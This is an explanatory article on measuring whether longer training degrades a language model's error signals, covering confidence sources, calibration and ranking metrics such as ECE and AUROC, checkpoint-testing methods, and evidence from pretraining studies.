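# Does Longer Training Make a Language Model Worse at Signaling Its Own Errors?

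## What it means for a model to signal its own errors

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots answer questions this way, and their wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones. An error signal is anything the model produces that helps distinguish them, such as a low probability or an "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that two models that are each right 90% of the time differ a great deal in practice if only one of them signals its errors.

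Developers keep training a model because its answers get better. Whether its error signals also get better depends on the signal, the measure and the kind of training.

### One question, five signals

The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the drug's target, answers G12C on some runs and G12D on others, under identical instructions. That uncertainty can show up in five places.

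Token probability is the most direct. For each possible next token the model's last layer outputs a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that only "C" and "D" are live options after "KRAS G12". If the logit for "C" is higher by 1, softmax gives it 73%; if it is higher by 3, 95%. Because of the exponential, small changes in logits can move confidence a long way. A whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ gets the product of its token probabilities:

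$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \cdots\; p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Another problem remains because probability is split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem. Farquhar and colleagues ask the question ten times, group two answers together if each entails the other, and compute the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$. If all ten answers are identical, the entropy is 0; if seven are G12C and three are G12D, it is 0.61. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it misses any error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text. The score is also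 coarse because the number of samples limits how many values it can take, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

Stated confidence is a probability or a phrase of doubt in the model's own output, usually because the prompt asked for one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a closely related measure, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model an answer it has just produced, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to "True".

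A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes the question. A researcher runs the model on many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits a classifier, often a linear one, to predict the label without changing the model's weights. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, did this on 16 question sets and predicted correctness well above chance on many of them, even for models that had only been pretrained. But a probe fitted to one set usually fell to near chance on another, with mathematics sets a partial exception. A probe therefore shows what someone with labeled answers to similar questions can extract from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information.

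The last signal is abstention, where the model declines to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first round, it had to choose an answer and got 63.7% right. When given a fifth option to decline, it declined 56.6% of the time and got 69.1% of the rest right, a modest gain for skipping more than half the questions. It was less likely to decline when its token confidence in the first round was higher, and the chance of declining was one half at a confidence of about 77%. In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, they added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations, and the abstention rate varied between 7.0% and 66.5%.

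Abstention looks like a confidence score plus a cut-off. A model that declines less often after more training may have a worse confidence score, or it may only have a lower cut-off. The abstention rate alone does not show which.

### Calibration and separability

A confidence score, from any of these sources, is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. It can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so if a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Separability is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute level.

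The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower ECE is better, but even a model with a perfect score of 0 may not signal its errors. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. ECE also uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed difference, average confidence minus accuracy, does. The result also depends on how answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while many others use bins of equal width, so ECE figures from two papers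 are only loosely comparable.

The Brier score does without bins. With $\hat p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is again better, and a model that gives 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest only when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score divides into three parts: calibration, resolution (how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence) and uncertainty. The uncertainty part is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is overall accuracy, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%. This complicates comparisons between two stages of training, because a model can improve its Brier score just by getting more questions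 right, without getting better at signaling which ones it gets wrong.

For separability the standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is worse than the idea. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

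Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the right answer and $s^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so adding ten points to every confidence doesn't change it. A model's confidence can therefore be much too high and still separate right answers from wrong ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to read handwritten digits. Its wrong answers had an average probability of 86%, but the probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97.

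AUROC also has a weakness, because someone must first decide which answers are right. This is easy for multiple choice, but for free text, researchers often score an answer's overlap with a reference answer and count it as right if the score reaches a threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions. Token probability looked worse than the other confidence scores when the threshold was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8.

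### How far the signals disagree

The five signals often differ. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on the same questions and reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models in that paper, Gemma-3-4B, was right about 16% of the time.

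A probe on a model's activations can give a different signal from the model's stated confidence or its answers. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained to predict news events. Their probe and the model's stated confidence ranked its forecasts equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had about half the calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers gave no sign of which ones were wrong, but a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

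Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence, at 0.702, beats token probability in the first case and loses to it in the second, yet many papers do not report which text they used. Changing the text moved the gap between the two signals in ECE by 0.287, while changing how ECE was computed moved it by only 0.005 to 0.027. The prompt is therefore a bigger concern than the binning method when comparing earlier and later versions of a model.

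### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token. The quantity it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

On text the model has not seen before, cross-entropy loss favors calibrated token probabilities. Suppose that in some context "C" comes next 60% of the time and "D" 40%. A model that gives "C" probability $p$ and "D" the rest has an average loss of $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The probabilities are calibrated to what people write, even when it is false.

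Pretraining produces a base model, which does not really answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues at length about executive orders and calendar trivia. A fine-tuned model of the same size answers in two sentences. This difference complicates comparisons between models before and after fine-tuning, because token probabilities are available at every stage, but stated confidence and abstention are hard to get from a base model without worked examples in the prompt.

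Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the cross-entropy loss and swaps the text for a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Then the objective changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward $r$:

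$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy saved before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, optimizes the same objective directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

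Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective as the expected reward over the model's sampled responses. In the 60/40 case, suppose "C" is the right answer to 60% of the questions that look alike to the model. A model that answers "C" with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, or $0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. A bare right-or-wrong reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty, whereas cross-entropy holds it at 60%. This arithmetic is a good reason to measure how far real training runs move in that direction.

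### What "longer" can mean

Longer training means something different in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other two. In pretraining, it means more tokens, most of them new to the model. The models in Kadavath and colleagues were trained on 850 billion tokens, while Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model from late 2025 in Lambert's list, was trained on 25 trillion. In supervised fine-tuning, it usually means more epochs, or passes over the same small dataset. The model can then lower its loss by memorizing particular examples, so the argument from unseen text no longer applies. In reinforcement learning, it means more steps, each with freshly sampled answers and new rewards. Lambert reports that as RLVR runs grew longer, many developers dropped the KL penalty so that the model could explore further from its starting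 point. A long RLVR run may therefore constrain the model less than a short RLHF run did.

Longer reasoning at answer time differs from longer training because it changes the text before the answer, not the model's weights. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. This reasoning may not change the stated confidence much. On questions like those in its training, Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of their forecasting model answer without reasoning, and its average confidence on each question correlated at 0.90 with the confidence it gave after reasoning.

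### Three questions in place of one

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Their position paper has no new experiments, but the view is common. Cohen and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's activations more informative about its errors, but their results are less clear. Their probe did better on the tuned model on 11 of the 16 question sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only 7 of 16 for Qwen3-14B. Both claims could be true, because the first is about the level of confidence in a model's output and the second is about what a classifier can detect in its activations.

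Whether longer training makes a model worse at signaling its errors is therefore three questions. The first is whether confidence drifts away from accuracy, which ECE and the signed gap measure. The second is whether confidence becomes worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. The third is whether the model's words and refusals stop reflecting information about its errors that a probe or its token probabilities still contain, which can be tested only by comparing several signals on the same answers. These problems have different remedies. Rescaling confidence after training may be enough to correct drift, and anyone with the necessary access can still read an unexpressed signal. A ranking that has decayed in every signal is more serious, because no rescaling that keeps the order of the answers can restore it.

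## How to test whether more training has weakened the error signal

To test this, a developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and asks each one the same questions. The developer then checks whether confidence drifts away from accuracy, whether it becomes less reliable at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and whether stated confidence diverges from the other signals. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything except the weights constant. But later checkpoints also get different questions wrong, and that alone can make the error signal look weaker when it isn't.

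### Fix the questions, the prompt and the grading

The test needs questions that are chosen before training starts and kept out of the training data. It needs enough of them for the last and most accurate checkpoint to make a fair number of mistakes, because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on medical specialty examinations, reports AUROC only where a model has at least five right and five wrong answers, which is a very low minimum. GPT-6 Luna made only four errors in each of two languages, so the paper reports no AUROC for it in either.

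The next step is to write one prompt and use it word for word at every checkpoint. This is hard when comparing a base model with a chat model, because a chat model normally sees its input inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effects of tuning and the template separately. On a multiple-choice test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066. The instruction-tuned version had an ECE of 0.118 with the same plain prompt and 0.167 with the chat template, so the template accounted for about half of the rise. Across all six models, the template accounted for a much smaller share, about 2.7 of the 15.8 percentage points. A developer who tests a tuned checkpoint in both formats can tell how much of a change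 comes from the weights.

Confidence also depends on where the answer appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models to rate an answer that appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's reply, depending on the confidence score.

Grading needs the same care, because training can change how long a model's answers are. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had to revise earlier results because the automatic grader compared each whole answer with a list of accepted ones, and often marked a right answer wrong when it was part of a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgments found that the grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0% and its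 AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first to third among four models.

According to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), grading errors that are unrelated to confidence pull AUROC toward 0.5. Mistral's AUROC was too high before correction, so its grading errors probably correlated with low confidence. Researchers should therefore grade a sample of answers from the first and last checkpoints by hand. For long answers that vary in quality, Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration, which checks whether average quality falls as uncertainty rises and needs no cut-off between right and wrong answers.

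### Save checkpoints and compute several confidence scores

The test requires checkpoints from the start of training, the end and several points between, with the number of tokens, epochs or reinforcement learning steps recorded for each. With only two checkpoints, researchers can measure the overall change in the error signal but can't tell whether it declined steadily or dropped at one point, such as a switch from one kind of training to another.

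At each checkpoint, measure token probability, agreement among repeated samples, and stated confidence. If there are enough labeled questions to fit a new probe each time, include its score too. Keep the sampling settings the same across checkpoints. Store every answer with its scores and its grade, because you can calculate all the measures below from those records.

The test needs separate scores for answer probabilities and stated confidence, because tuning can make one better calibrated and the other worse. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice question sets. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. A developer who measured only stated confidence would have concluded in those six comparisons that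 tuning had improved calibration. One score also can't reliably be used to estimate the other. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between stated and logit-based confidence of 0.26 in base models and about zero in instruction-tuned ones.

Base models also cannot state their confidence reliably. Proskurina and colleagues found that, on one question set, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 1.6% for its answer probabilities and 59.1% for its stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, dropped a planned hypothesis because the base model stated no confidence when it was continuing text. Small tuned models may also need specific training to state their confidence usefully. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated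 confidence of a tuned Gemma 3 4B was close to useless until the model was trained to match how often ten sampled answers agreed. After that training, its AUROC on new trivia questions was 0.774, against 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets.

If stated confidence improves between a base model and a tuned one, the tuned model may only have learned to report a number. Token probability and repeated sampling are safer scores for that comparison, and stated confidence is best kept for comparing checkpoints that can all follow the instruction to report it. It also helps to get the answer first and ask for confidence in a second step, as Proskurina and colleagues did. When Cacioli switched to a prompt with ten confidence categories, accuracy in five of the seven tuned models fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%.

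### Report accuracy, ECE and AUROC together

Suppose an early checkpoint answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and 25 of them are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so ECE is 0. For AUROC, pair each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones and count ties as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{45 \times 25 + \tfrac{1}{2}(45 \times 5 + 25 \times 25)}{70 \times 30} = \frac{1550}{2100} = 0.738$$

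Now suppose more training changes none of the answers but raises the two confidence levels to 0.99 and 0.90. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.40, so ECE is 0.245. AUROC is still 0.738, because the order of the answers is the same. The confidence levels are now too high, but a threshold between them separates the answers as well as before. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* gives a real example, in which a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but still had an AUROC of 0.811.

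The opposite failure is easier to miss. If 70% of answers are correct and every answer gets a confidence of 0.70, ECE is 0 but AUROC is 0.5. A developer who tracked only ECE would see a perfect score at both this checkpoint and the first. AUROC can also fall below 0.5, when confidence tends to be higher on wrong answers. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), which compares several stages of training, calls this inverse calibration.

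### When training changes which answers are wrong

Those examples kept accuracy at 70%. Real training usually raises it, and then AUROC can fall even though nothing has gone wrong.

Go back to the first checkpoint, which had 25 errors at a confidence of 0.5 and 5 errors at 0.9. Suppose that training turns 20 of the low-confidence errors into right answers with a confidence of 0.9 and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises to 90%. There are now 65 right answers at 0.9 and 25 at 0.5, with 5 errors at each level:

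$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{65 \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(65 \times 5 + 25 \times 5)}{90 \times 10} = \frac{550}{900} = 0.611$$

AUROC has fallen from 0.738 to 0.611. ECE has risen from 0 to 0.12 because 83% of the answers left at a confidence of 0.5 are right, which makes the model underconfident. These changes look like damage even though every remaining error has the same confidence as before. There are still only 5 confident errors, but their share of all errors has risen from a sixth to half because training removed errors that were easy to spot.

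This is the composition effect. Each model's AUROC is computed on its own right and wrong answers, so it depends on which errors training removes. Having fewer errors does not change AUROC by itself, because the measure does not depend on the overall proportion of right and wrong answers, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe the same problem in reverse for image classifiers. A training method that makes a classifier less accurate may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC.

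The effect is probably common in language models, because more training is likely to first fix errors on questions that the model was already close to answering correctly. It could explain any report that AUROC fell while accuracy rose, unless someone has ruled it out.

### Other measures that mislead

Average precision is a poor choice for comparing checkpoints because it depends on the error rate. It ranks answers from least to most confident, calculates the share of errors among the answers up to and including each error, and averages those shares. If confidence carries no information, the result is roughly the error rate. With a useless signal, an early checkpoint that gets 60% of questions wrong would score about 0.60, and a late one that gets 10% wrong would score about 0.10. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this measure is typically highest at the beginning of training, when errors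 are plentiful.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) shows how much the error rate can affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates. Individual image classifiers scored 48.2% on a dataset where their error rate was 8.0%, and 77.9% on a harder one where it was 41.8%. On the prediction-rejection ratio, which adjusts for the error rate, they scored higher on the easier dataset.

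ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.62, of which 36 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.68, of which 29 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, they fall into two bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.10. A developer should therefore use the same bins at every checkpoint.

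The test also needs enough answers in each bin. If a bin holds ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, its accuracy will differ from 0.70 by an average of 0.11 by chance. With a hundred answers, the average difference falls to 0.04. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance differences don't cancel out, and a small test makes every model look miscalibrated.

ECE also depends on which confidence scores it includes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model to rate all four options, including those it would not have chosen, and found that tuning made the stated percentages less well calibrated for all six models. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer and found that calibration improved in most cases. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

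Finally, rounding can create ties between confidence scores. If a logit is far above the others, the computer rounds its softmax probability to exactly 1, and all answers with that probability share one rank. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect on a highly accurate image classifier. Its AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers, although its predictions were the same. A less accurate and less confident classifier had the same AUROC with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers on the same images. Because a later checkpoint is more confident than an early one, rounding may distort its ranking more. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax.

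Higher precision does not help with stated confidence, because the model repeats the same few numbers. In Cacioli's test of seven small tuned models, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more on an average of 91.7% of answers. Their AUROC values, 0.527 to 0.683, depended on the few answers below 95%. The paper proposes rejecting the score, before running any other measure, if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of answers fall on the same side of 50% confidence. The second rule is too strict for an easy test, since a model that is right 97% of the time should nearly always be confident.

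### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a user accepts more of a model's answers, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The curve therefore reflects both how many errors the model makes and how well its confidence separates them from correct answers.

In the composition example, the early checkpoint has a risk of 10% at half coverage, 21% at 70% coverage and 30% at full coverage. The later checkpoint's risk at the same levels is 7%, 7% and 10%. Anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept is better off with the later checkpoint at every coverage level, despite its lower AUROC.

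Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under this curve (AURC) as the main measure. Two years later, some of the same researchers found a flaw in it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors, so it can get worse when accuracy or ranking improves. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all questions instead of by the accepted ones. With $a$ for accuracy, it comes to

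$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This is the average risk, over all levels of coverage, that an answer is both wrong and accepted. Lower is better. For the four cases so far, with ties broken at random:

| Case | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Risk at half coverage | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 70% | 0 | 0.738 | 10% | 0.100 |
| Confidence raised to 0.99 and 0.90 | 70% | 0.245 | 0.738 | 10% | 0.100 |
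| Confidence of 0.70 for every answer | 70% | 0 | 0.500 | 30% | 0.150 |
| Twenty low-confidence errors corrected | 90% | 0.120 | 0.611 | 7% | 0.040 |

AUROC and AUGRC agree about the first three cases and disagree about the last. A theorem in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) helps explain why. If two models have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve (whose area is AUROC) throughout exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. A conflict like the one in the last row can occur only if the models differ in accuracy.

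AUGRC is the right measure for choosing which checkpoint to release. It is less suited to testing whether the error signal has weakened, because a large enough gain in accuracy can improve AUGRC even when the signal has become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

### Fixed question subsets

A better test for a loss of ranking compares the two checkpoints only on questions whose grade did not change. The composition example has 80 of these, 70 that both checkpoints got right and 10 that both got wrong. AUROC on this subset is 0.571 at both checkpoints, so the whole fall from 0.738 to 0.611 came from the 20 questions that the model learned to answer. If AUROC had fallen on the subset too, the confidence score would have become worse at separating the same right answers from the same wrong ones.

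Proskurina and colleagues used a similar restriction when they compared the wording of the models' explanations. They kept only questions where the base and tuned models chose the same answer and gave explanations that the researchers could match in length. This left 904 to 1,104 of the 1,200 questions.

The subset leaves out every question whose result changed, so a developer should report those separately and look most closely at the ones the model used to get right and now gets wrong. If the model is highly confident in these new errors, training has created mistakes that are hard to catch, and a test on unchanged questions will miss them.

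### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

AUROC estimates are noisy when there are few errors. In the composition example, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.83 for the first checkpoint, which made 30 errors, and 0.44 to 0.78 for the second, which made 10. Narrowing the second interval to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 115 errors, or roughly 1,150 questions at 90% accuracy.

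Since both checkpoints answer the same questions, the better method is a paired bootstrap. You draw a new set of questions at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and compute the difference in AUROC between the checkpoints on that set. You do this 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use this method for ECE, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses it to compare AUROC values. The latter paper also set in advance a minimum AUROC difference of 0.05 for a gap to count as meaningful. Setting a minimum is useful because, with enough questions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

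The bootstrap accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the order of the examples and other random choices differ. A developer can repeat the run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices, and check whether the decline appears each time. Jaeger and colleagues averaged five runs on most of their datasets and ten on one where the results were especially volatile. Few developers can afford to repeat a large pretraining run. Those who can't can use the variation between neighboring checkpoints as a rough estimate of the noise, though it is probably too low.

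### Reading the result

| Change from an earlier to a later checkpoint | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| ECE rises, AUROC stays the same | Confidence has drifted away from accuracy | That errors are harder to pick out |
| ECE stays low, AUROC falls toward 0.5, accuracy stays the same | This confidence score ranks answers less well | That the other signals have weakened |
| Accuracy rises and AUROC falls, but not on questions with unchanged grades | The mix of errors has changed | That any remaining error is harder to spot |
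| AUROC also falls on questions with unchanged grades | Ranking has weakened on those questions | That another training run would do the same |
| Average precision falls as accuracy rises | Errors are rarer | Whether ranking has changed |
| Stated confidence gets worse, token probability or a probe does not | The model's words reflect less of the information it still holds | That the information is gone |
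| Stated confidence improves from base to tuned model | The model reports a more useful number | That its other signals have improved |

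## Testing the effect of pretraining length

Theory gives a stronger reason to expect calibration from pretraining than from any later stage. It also predicts that longer pretraining won't harm calibration as long as the loss on unseen text keeps falling. A few studies have tracked confidence across checkpoints, and most of their results fit this prediction, though one result on GPT-2 seems not to.

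### Why next-token training favors calibration

Suppose a model gives its favored answer 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss with a simple rule: whenever confidence is 70%, move ten points from the favored answer to the others, in proportion to what they already have. The loss then rises by $\ln(0.7/0.6)$, or 0.154, on questions where the favored answer is right, and falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.288, where it is wrong. The average saving per question is

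$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 = 0.023$$

Training on cross-entropy keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss, so the model should learn a rule this simple. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* to explain why base models are often calibrated on whole answers even though they are trained on single tokens.

Their confidence score is agreement among repeated samples: the share $c$ of 50 answers that belong to the largest group with the same meaning. They then consider every adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of the largest group by a factor that depends only on $c$:

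$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } y \text{ is in the largest group} \\ p(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no choice of $\tau$ would lower its loss on those questions.

The theorem does not show that training ever reaches this point. To argue that it does, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement the model can easily learn, which is plausible but only partly supported by proof. They also have to explain when an adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it must shift probability at the first token, before the wording is fixed. It can do this if it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question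 alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

The theory therefore covers models trained only with cross-entropy, on questions that resemble their training text and for which the model can predict its own answer. It doesn't cover long mathematics problems, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. It also doesn't cover questions built around popular misconceptions, because they don't resemble the training text.

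Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a few words or a sentence, were well calibrated. When base models reasoned first, they became underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. The researchers also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original ones, to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. The models that could learn this easily were better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

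All of these models had finished training, so the experiments don't show how calibration changes during a run. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error had no relation to accuracy. This is weak evidence that longer training doesn't worsen calibration, since accuracy is only a rough proxy for training length.

The theory suggests that a longer run would harm calibration if it continued after the loss on held-out text began to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch this loss and stop before it rises, while people who train image classifiers often continue for as long as accuracy improves. An image classifier can therefore have a high held-out loss and poor calibration despite good accuracy.

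Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for easy improvements that training had missed. They recalibrated the next-token probabilities of 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi model families, and the loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%. This supports the theory, but loss is not a sensitive measure of miscalibration. If a model's loss is 2 per token, 0.34% of it is about 0.007, and giving 66% confidence where accuracy is 60% adds roughly that much.

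The theory covers calibration but not AUROC, so only measurements can show whether confidence gets better or worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones during pretraining.

### Calibration from checkpoint to checkpoint

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did an early study of this kind in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each, and tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version at steps 256 and 512 and then at roughly every doubling up to step 143,000. On next-token prediction, ECE fell very early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising. Training made a much bigger difference on facts from Wikipedia, where the model had to produce the first token of a name and the earliest checkpoints were almost always wrong.

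The third task was MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. ECE fell until the last checkpoint, when it rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rise may be a sign of overfitting, but they had no later checkpoint to test this. The rise is weak evidence of overfitting. The model's accuracy stayed barely above chance, near 25%, so ECE mostly reflects how far its average confidence was from 25%, and a rise at one checkpoint in a single run could easily be noise.

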